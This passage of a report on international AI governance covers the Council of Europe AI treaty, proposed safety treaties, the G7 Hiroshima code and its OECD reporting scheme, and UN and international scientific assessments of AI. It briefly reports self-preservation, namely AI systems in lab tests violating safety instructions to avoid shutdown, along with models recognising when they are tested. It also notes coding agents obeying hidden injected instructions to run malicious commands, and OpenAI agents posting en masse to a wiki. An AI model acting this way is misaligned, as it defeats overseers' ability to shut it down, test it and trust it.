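Staff first record what the software does, what data its maker used and what happens to the applicants it rejects. They may stop there if they decide the software is unsuitable. Otherwise, they consult people it could affect, such as disabled applicants and trade unions, and then estimate how serious the harm could be, how many people it could reach and how likely it is. If they find that the software marks down women who have taken career breaks, the mitigation plan could require the supplier to adjust the algorithm or a member of staff to review the rejections. ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA*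 suggests these two remedies for a biased hiring system. Staff repeat the assessment as the software or its use changes.

An auditor checking the same council against ISO/IEC 42001 would look at how it manages risks to its own objectives. HUDERIA starts with the risks to the applicant, so it suits a human rights treaty better.

It is only guidance, however. According to the Council of Europe's description, as reproduced by ICTlogy, parties may adopt it, adapt it or use another method, but they must meet the treaty's baseline rules on risk. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced that the Committee of Ministers had "approved" the COBRA resources, but in the Council's formal decision, the ministers' deputies only "took note" of them.

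### One ratification out of five

The treaty has only one of the five ratifications it needs, the EU's, and at least three of the other four must come from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database listed no other ratification as of late October.

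The 21 signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately. If they leave ratification to the EU, the three ratifications must come from the other 19 Council of Europe members, all of which have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

Several websites wrongly state that the treaty took effect on 1 November 2025. Werner (2024) gave this date in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has done neither.

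In more than two years, 20 states have signed the convention and none has ratified it, even though its designers chose general wording partly to make states more willing to be bound.

### Proposals for a treaty on catastrophic risk

The Framework Convention was not meant to deal with an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon. Researchers who worry about such outcomes have proposed separate treaties with far more specific duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends its own "conditional AI safety treaty", under which developers could continue building very large models only while public testers were satisfied that the risks were acceptable.

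Most of the proposals set their trigger by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Compute is also easier for governments to track than ideas are, because it depends on physical chips that they can count and that come from a small number of suppliers.

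The proposed thresholds differ widely. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, so the lower threshold would cover models that are now very old. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

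Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a number for the threshold. They would let AI safety institutes set and revise it, and they would not exempt a joint laboratory. Above the threshold, their proposed treaty would divide the checking as follows.

| Subject | Who checks | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model | AI safety institutes or other public bodies | Tests at agreed intervals during development, with access to the model's inner workings |
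| The developer | Accredited private auditors | Audits of security, risk management and safety culture |
| Use of computing power | Cloud companies, which report to a designated authority | Identity checks on customers and records of the compute they use |
| Compliance by states | Other parties, perhaps through an international inspectorate | Customs and financial data, satellite images, chip tracking and site inspections |

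If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure the developer paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and, according to the proposal, could be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

Both conditions make the Council of Europe an unlikely forum for such a treaty. The preamble to the Framework Convention allows for further instruments on specific issues, but the organisation's statute excludes defence from its remit. China took no part in the negotiations, so it could join the existing treaty only after entry into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

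The legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour a new framework convention outside the Council of Europe. It would start with broad duties and add detailed protocols later, as governments have done on climate change. To stop it from remaining vague, they would list the planned protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention has no such list.

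### Objections to a safety treaty

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and researchers disagree about whether to count the compute a developer uses after the initial training. Any threshold therefore needs frequent revision. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to review it, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for reviews as often as every couple of months. Treaty amendments are much slower. Under the Framework Convention, every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect. Letting the institutes set the threshold would solve this problem, but technical agencies would then decide which companies an international treaty covers, and some parliaments may refuse to ratify a treaty that gives them this power.

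The tests are a more serious weakness. Small changes in the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A worrying result also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. As the researcher Luca Righetti argues, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. He prefers tests that could persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners get further with the model's help.

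Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. An institute that must show a model is dangerous will rarely have enough evidence to order a pause. But few developers could show that their models are safe, because nobody can yet fully explain how these systems reach their conclusions. Miotti and Wasil want the burden on developers, as in other high-risk industries, but accept that full proof is impossible for now. Scholefield and colleagues lean the same way, since their treaty requires the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable. The treaty would have to define "acceptable" for governments to know what they were agreeing to.

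Governments would also have to trust one another's testers. For security reasons, an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. Other countries would have to accept the institute's findings about a company that the institute's government may regard as a national asset, and that government would also have to enforce a pause. Foreign inspectors could check whether a data centre was running a large training job, but this would not show whether the institute had judged the model honestly. The treaty would need a way for a second institute to repeat the most important tests.

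Other scholars consider a comprehensive treaty unrealistic in the near term. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick cite rivalry between the major powers and slow negotiations, and would start with non-binding agreements that might lead to a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues concede that the public and policymakers may act only after seeing concrete harm. In the meantime, they want governments to require security audits, identity checks by cloud companies and reports of AI incidents, all of which a country can introduce without waiting for a treaty.

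## The case for clubs of willing governments: the OECD, GPAI and the Hiroshima Process

A club of governments can act quickly because only its own members have to agree, whereas a treaty has to wait for ratifications and an ISO standard needs votes from dozens of national bodies. The G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, with the EU also taking part) started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023. It published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). By comparison, the Council of Europe took about five years to go from its first study of an AI treaty to a text that states could sign.

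A club's membership matters as much as its speed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Cohere and Mistral are all headquartered in G7 countries, so seven governments can reach most of the leading developers outside China. These governments are also similar enough to agree on a text without first debating the definition of human rights, and other countries can join later. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, called the Hiroshima package a "promising signal of international alignment".

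A weakness of these clubs is that members agree only to what each can already accept. The Hiroshima code of conduct is voluntary and lets each government apply it in its own way, so the United States and the EU could both endorse it while following very different policies at home.

### From a ministers' meeting to a shared definition

The Hiroshima texts build on work that began at an earlier G7 meeting in Japan. In April 2016 Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, proposed to her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu that they develop principles for AI research. The ministers agreed to pursue the idea with help from the OECD. After two years of conferences and studies, the OECD convened more than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society, who drafted a text between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles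 in May 2019. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them a month later.

Under the OECD's five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust and safe. The people who build or run it should be accountable for how it works. Five recommendations to governments cover research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. Governments revised the text in May 2024, after chatbots had spread, and added passages on misinformation and environmental sustainability.

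The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect than any of the principles. The 2019 version described a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. This suits a credit-scoring model better than a chatbot, which produces text and picks up much of its behaviour from training data. In November 2023 OECD members changed the definition to a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which now include "content".

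The EU's AI Act and the Framework Convention both use nearly the same definition of AI as the OECD, so a company that wants to know whether its software counts as AI can expect much the same answer under either. This is the best evidence for the club method, since a non-binding text that a few dozen governments agreed on became part of binding law elsewhere. But a definition is easy to share, because it settles which systems a law covers and leaves open what their makers have to do.

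### GPAI and the climate panel that governments did not build

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body that assesses climate research for governments. The Trump administration stayed out at first because its officials worried that the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and hold back innovation. The founders settled for a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). It launched in June 2020 with the EU and 14 countries, including the United States, which had joined shortly before.

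GPAI worked differently from the climate panel. The IPCC reviews published research on a subject, and governments then approve the summary line by line. GPAI's experts ran applied projects in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They advised governments on using AI against climate change, for example, and collected case studies of AI in workplaces. In 2023 experts from the responsible AI group proposed that developers should have to supply a reliable way of detecting a model's output before releasing the model. Some of this was useful, but no GPAI report became a common reference for governments in the way that IPCC assessments have.

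GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work in July 2024. The OECD already hosted GPAI's secretariat and had built its own expert network and committee of AI officials, so many of the same governments were supporting two overlapping bodies. The merged partnership kept GPAI's name and gave countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, equal standing with OECD members.

In its written submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, the OECD said the GPAI community includes more than 500 experts, working in groups on subjects such as AI incidents, AI agents and computing power. Countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have helped design an AI Policy Toolkit, meant to give governments practical guidance on applying the OECD's AI principles. The UN has since taken up the idea of an expert panel on AI like the one on climate change.

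### The Hiroshima code and its 39 questions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems. It asks them to take 11 actions:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
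3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about incidents with other organisations;
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
8. prioritise research on safety and on risks to society;
9. prioritise AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease;
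10. help develop and adopt international technical standards;
11. protect personal data and intellectual property.

At first, nobody was responsible for checking whether developers followed the code. In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring it and asked the OECD for a method, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and opened the reporting scheme in February 2025. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

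| Section | Questions | One thing it asks about | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 8 | How the company tests a model before it leaves development | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Reporting on AI systems | 5 | Where its training data comes from | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Whether it reports incidents publicly | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
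| Identifying AI content | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks output | 7, 10 |
| Safety research | 4 | What it does about social and environmental risks | 1, 7, 8 |
| Wider benefits | 4 | Whether it supports training in digital skills | 9 |

A company answers mostly in its own words, at any length, and confirms that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the company is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied links that work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the report in full. It expects a new report every year and may remove a company from its list of participants if the company misses a year, gives inaccurate information or acts against what it reported.

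Companies write their Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports for quite different readers. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file. Some were writing for the G7 and the OECD, and some for regulators at home. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for clients, who might use the report to choose a supplier. Others wanted to reassure the public. Many valued the exercise because departments that rarely talked to each other had to agree on an answer. One interviewee thought that if investors came to value the reports, they could give companies a strong reason to take part.

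### Who has filed, and who has not

The OECD's public list held 60 reports at the end of November 2026, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Each year includes an unnamed American entry. The 2025 entry is certainly Google's, because Google filed that year and no other entry fits, and the 2026 entry presumably is too. If so, the reports come from 44 organisations, and Google has filed twice, as have Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere filed for the first time in 2026.

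Meta, xAI and Mistral have never filed a report. Meta and Mistral helped to shape the framework, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the reason. Chinese developers cannot take part, because a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD AI Principles.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. Amazon did not. By May, more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, had pledged to use the new version of the questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of them had filed by the end of November. Under the pilot's rules, Amazon could be removed from the list of participants because its only report is now more than a year old.

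The growth has mostly come from smaller firms and from companies that use AI rather than build large models. Ten of the 35 reports in 2026 came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year, including one from the Paris transport operator RATP. None had come from France in 2025. The G7 wrote its code for developers of the most advanced AI, but a wider range of companies report because the OECD chose to use its general definition of an AI system for the reporting scheme, and that definition covers far more ordinary software.

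### One answer on testing

Question 1c asks how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond development, and mentions red-teaming as one method, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gave one of the fuller replies.

OpenAI wrote that it uses both human and automated red-teaming. Before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They could try successive versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also named organisations that had helped test its models, including the American and British safety institutes and the independent groups METR and Apollo, and linked to documents describing some of the results.

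A journalist could use this answer to ask METR whether it had enough time and access, and a rival could use it to compare its own testing programme with OpenAI's. But the answer does not include how many serious weaknesses the testers found or how many OpenAI fixed before release. It also leaves out what result would have stopped the launch and who would have made that decision.

It came closer in its reply to question 1a, on how it classifies risks. A model that OpenAI rates "High" for a dangerous capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that it rates "Critical" needs them before development can continue. This is a real rule, but how strict it is depends on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI gave no test for that there.

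Anthropic answered the same question about testing with a single sentence referring readers to a section of its own website. Most of the answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) take this form. One reasonable argument for this is that it saves the duplicate work that interoperability is supposed to remove, because the web page, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, describes each practice once and lists the pledges it relates to, including the G7 code and promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit. But Anthropic can change the page at any time, so the report is no longer a fixed record of what the company told the G7 in April 2025.

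### What analysts found in the reports

For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports informative but "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate existing practices from planned or experimental ones. This was partly because of how the questions were worded, since many ask whether a company does something without requiring it to explain how.

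The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages, Fayston Preparatory School's in South Korea to 14, and Anthropic's to 10.

They also found that the leading developers, which faced intense public scrutiny and had the staff to answer fully, sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies and relied on links to documents they had already published. If that pattern continues, the scheme will yield the least new information about the companies for which the G7 wrote the code.

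The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* was more positive about the first 20 reports. It noted that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that several participants had clarified internal roles while preparing their answers. It also found limited use of watermarks and similar tools, even though the code devotes one of its 11 actions to them. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that the companies emphasised EU legislation as a source for how they govern AI. Some of the good practice they reported may therefore owe more to binding law than to the voluntary code.

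None of these studies shows that the scheme has made AI safer. Ema and colleagues spoke only to organisations that had chosen to file, seven of them Japanese and four American. Bogen and colleagues recruited their survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. The Brookings Institution, which published their study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three of the companies whose reports they assessed. The claim that reporting improves coordination inside a company is plausible, but it rests on what the companies told researchers.

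The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version has separate tracks for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It is also simpler for small firms and takes account of AI agents. Companies can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them. In its press release, the OECD (2026) said that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices", which was not true of the first round. Separate tracks should make the reports easier to compare. The OECD published most of the 2026 reports on 2 October, and its analysis of them will be the first real test of the new version.

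### Defining and counting AI incidents

A questionnaire about procedures cannot show how often things go wrong. To measure that, governments need to agree on what to count, and the OECD has proposed definitions. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights or other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

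Suppose a hospital's software recommends a dangerous dose. If a nurse gives the dose and the patient falls ill, this is an incident, but if she notices the error in time, it is a hazard. Hazards are worth recording for the same reason that aviation regulators collect reports of near misses, which are more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting format with 29 criteria, which governments can adapt to their own laws. It also runs a public monitor that uses language models to find and classify incidents and hazards in news reports. The monitor is cheap and covers many countries, but it counts only what journalists write about. A rise in the total may mean more accidents or just more coverage, and the monitor cannot detect events that companies keep private.

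An episode in 2026 shows how much depends on companies. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reported that the company thought it "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. The article added that the case did not fit neatly into the EU code of practice's categories of security breach and serious harm. The OECD's definition of a hazard might cover it if someone showed that such behaviour could plausibly cause harm.

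By then, OpenAI had taken part in the Hiroshima scheme for more than a year. Action 4 of the code concerns sharing information about incidents, and question 1d asks whether a company uses incident reports to identify risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" in 2025, and the form required no further detail. Question 4f asks whether and how companies share information about incidents, but no question asks them to list the incidents they have had. Adding such a question, with the OECD's own definitions, would be a simple improvement, though it might lead some companies to stop filing.

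Meanwhile, other governments are writing their own rules. The reporting provisions in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, cover four categories of risk, and Tanner and colleagues note that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an incident. If each jurisdiction counts different things, their figures can't be combined. The OECD's incident definitions could prevent this, just as its definition of an AI system helped align the scope of laws, but only if legislators adopt them before they settle on their own.

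### Whose club is it?

The obvious complaint about the OECD and the G7 is that rich countries write the rules and then invite everyone else to accept them. In its submission to the Global Dialogue, the OECD asked the UN to build on definitions that governments had already agreed on and to avoid duplication. This is sensible, but a country that had no part in those agreements might take it as a request to adopt other countries' definitions.

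Defenders can point to several ways for other governments to take part. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to its AI Principles, and GPAI has members on six continents. In May 2024 Japan started a Friends Group for governments that support the Hiroshima Process. The group began with more than 49 members, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in January 2026.

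Membership of the Friends Group brings little influence, though. The members did not write the code, and their 2026 action plan consists of voluntary workshops, information sharing and studies. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Singapore's media regulator and Fayston Preparatory School lead one project, which compares the Hiroshima questionnaire with national rules, according to the ministry's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026).

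In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues found that the eligibility rules prevent organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, from filing a report. There seems to be no good reason for this. If a government endorses the code, developers in its country should be able to report to the scheme that monitors it, and the OECD could change the rules without reopening the code.

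### Answers that nobody checks

The OECD will publish almost anything a company writes in its report. This is a serious objection, because the companies with the most to hide also have the most reason to describe their practices vaguely.

Publishing a report gives companies some reason to be accurate. Employees, customers and rivals can read it and may know when it is wrong, and a company that misleads the public about its safety practices may face legal action under consumer protection law. This pressure works only on specific statements, because a claim to take a "multi-faceted approach" to risk is too vague to be shown to be false.

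Companies resist going further. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly, worried that a crude score would ignore differences between industries and discourage companies from taking part. Ema and colleagues concluded that external audits might work better outside the scheme. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what the review found. This seems the better idea. It would cost the OECD almost nothing and add little work for companies that already pay for audits, such as those with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Readers could then tell which claims rest only on the company's word.

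### The G7 leaders' silence at Évian

Version 2.0 was launched alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

The leaders were still interested in AI. One of their nine declarations, on children's safety online, committed them to AI systems suited to the user's age, coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and more harmonised rules among advanced economies. They also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral were among the guests, so the leaders could have asked Meta and Mistral about their missing reports. The leaders also discussed regulation with technology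 executives over a working lunch.

The omission may not mean much. Leaders choose new subjects each year, and the OECD runs the scheme day today, so it does not need their endorsement at every summit. In a summary published by the OECD, GPAI's ministers have listed wider participation in the scheme among their priorities. Most of the 2026 reports also appeared after the Évian summit.

Still, companies need a reason to take part in a voluntary scheme, and recognition from heads of government is one of the few rewards the G7 can offer for free. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments offer a more durable reward by counting a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems or award funding. A health ministry choosing between two suppliers could, for example, ask both for a current report with independently audited sections. Each government could do this under its own purchasing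 rules, without waiting for the other members.

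## The case for a scientific panel modelled on the climate panel

Readers of the Hiroshima reports cannot verify most of what companies say in them, and few governments can either. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up with rapid changes in AI. Advocates of a scientific panel want experts from many countries to assess the evidence once, in public, for all governments.

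Supporters of a panel argue that governments cannot agree on rules unless they agree on the facts. Suppose one government expects AI agents to do weeks of a programmer's work unsupervised within a year, while another thinks progress is about to stall. The first will want tests before release, and the second will see them as a pointless cost. A panel may stop the two governments from arguing about how capable AI systems already are, but it cannot make their goals the same.

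Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They wrote that progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation had depended on shared scientific understanding, though such understanding does not guarantee cooperation. They expected AI to be harder than climate change because its effects are harder to measure and predict, and because governments see more of their strategic interests at stake.

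### How the climate panel works

The climate panel, the IPCC, assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments meet in a plenary to set the rules and decide what each report will cover. Scientists then do the assessment in three working groups, on the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to limit warming.

Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors. The Bureau, an elected group of scientists, chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions, gender and experience. Outside experts comment on the first two drafts, and governments also comment on the second. The authors have to consider every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors worked through about 78,000 comments.

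Government delegates must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. A delegation can therefore get a sentence softened or dropped, but it cannot insert a claim that the evidence does not support. The process is tedious, but a government that has approved each line will find it awkward to dispute the science later in treaty talks.

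An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, about twice the three years that ISO normally allows for a standard, which is already slow for AI. Line-by-line approval may also distort the result. Pouget and colleagues noted accusations that the IPCC had made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate science has become more politicised.

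### What to copy and what to leave out

Pouget and colleagues thought no single body could give every government a voice, cover every subject and still keep up with the technology, so they proposed two reports.

The UN would produce the first report, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks and could take several years. Independent scientists would write the second report every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Pouget and colleagues rejected IPCC-style government approval for the second report because it would turn any forecast into a negotiation. They also rejected the IPCC's reliance on peer-reviewed papers because it would exclude much of the best AI research, which often appears outside journals.

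Pouget and colleagues also considered two other scientific bodies as models for the UN. In IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, governments scrutinize summaries in less detail before approving them, and authors may use government reports and indigenous knowledge. This flexibility made its work less consistent and less relevant to policy. In UNSCEAR, the UN committee on radiation, governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards.

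The second report needed a host. A network of AI safety institutes would have the technical knowledge but few member countries. The OECD had a good record of producing annual reports but was seen as a rich countries' club, and the International Science Council was more inclusive but less well funded. Pouget and colleagues advised against giving this report to the UN, although they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable choice if governments could manage only one report.

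In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* suggested a compromise in which experts would write the annual report and an advisory council would review it and add footnotes. Objectors could then record their views without deleting anyone else's.

The General Assembly adopted neither plan. Supporters and critics soon called its new body an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), but the UN Panel's reports do not go to governments for approval. The Panel is closer to the radiation committee, the model that Pouget and colleagues liked least, and it must report every year.

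### How the UN chose 40 experts

The General Assembly created the Panel in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, on the advice of an expert body that the Secretary-General had set up. Oweke describes a dispute over the Panel's independence during the negotiations. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance.

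The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules for the UN Panel, so they passed a vague resolution. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest, review drafts and settle disagreements. The UN Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must decide these procedures themselves.

More than 2,600 people answered an open call for members. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Russia, China and the United States' European allies voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The other 72 UN members did not vote. The experts' three-year term began on 12 February 2026, as Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre notes.

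The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They serve in a personal capacity, so the American vote did not keep Americans off the Panel. Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

### What the preliminary report found

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa told journalists that the members had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures went up only to May.

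| Subject | What the Panel reported |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a mathematics test, they rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. |
| Who builds AI | American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Of all notable models, 91% came from the private sector. |
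| Jobs | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data showed almost no effect. |
| Security | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. |
| Children | In 11 countries of the global South, an estimated 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. |
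| Governance | 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. |

The Panel's most serious warning was that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes reassuring test results less informative.

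The Panel described an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence to make good decisions, but may miss the chance to act if they wait for it to become clear. This is a reason to publish early and to expect mistakes. The haste shows in one statistic that differs between two parts of the report. According to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is "roughly 60%", the baseline is 1940, and the claim applies only to the United States.

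The findings on benefits are more specific than most official writing on the subject. AI helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat the patients it identified. In a Turkish experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice scores by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later performance. A health or education ministry can use findings like these even if it will never regulate a frontier developer.

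### The International AI Safety Report

A second body of experts was already assessing AI when the UN created its Panel. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Bengio became the report's chair. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

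A team of independent experts writes the report from existing research, including work that has not been peer-reviewed. Governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts and can record a dissent but have no veto. In 2024 the Irish adviser recorded a dissent, calling the interim report's tone "excessively negative". Britain set the procedure on its own and gave the chair full editorial control. This sped up the work but left other governments with little ownership of it.

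More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

| | IPCC | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Bureau, from nominations | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair and his team; governments nominate advisers |
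| Subject | Climate change | Benefits, risks and effects of all non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments | Set the scope, comment, approve the summary line by line | Appoint the members | Comment through advisers |
| Interval | Five to seven years | One year, with shorter briefs in between | About one year |
| Recommends policy | No | No | No |

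The two AI reports largely agree about frontier models. Both find that capabilities are advancing quickly, that safeguards are unreliable and that some models can tell a test from real use. Both also use the term "evidence dilemma". Their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be, because Bengio leads both efforts and they rely on much of the same research.

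The Safety Report and the UN Panel differ mainly in scope. The report leaves out recommendation algorithms, facial recognition and most other specialised systems, which already affect far more people in some countries than frontier models do. The UN Panel can cover these, along with farming, schools, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI developers neglect.

The complaint about duplication is therefore fair only for the frontier chapters. Pouget and colleagues, who wanted two reports, suggested that the UN formally request the independent one each year and use it as an input, while still taking evidence from elsewhere so that no country felt excluded. This would suit the present arrangement well, because the Panel's members could then spend more time on subjects with little evidence, such as AI's effects on informal workers in poor countries.

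### Two briefs since July

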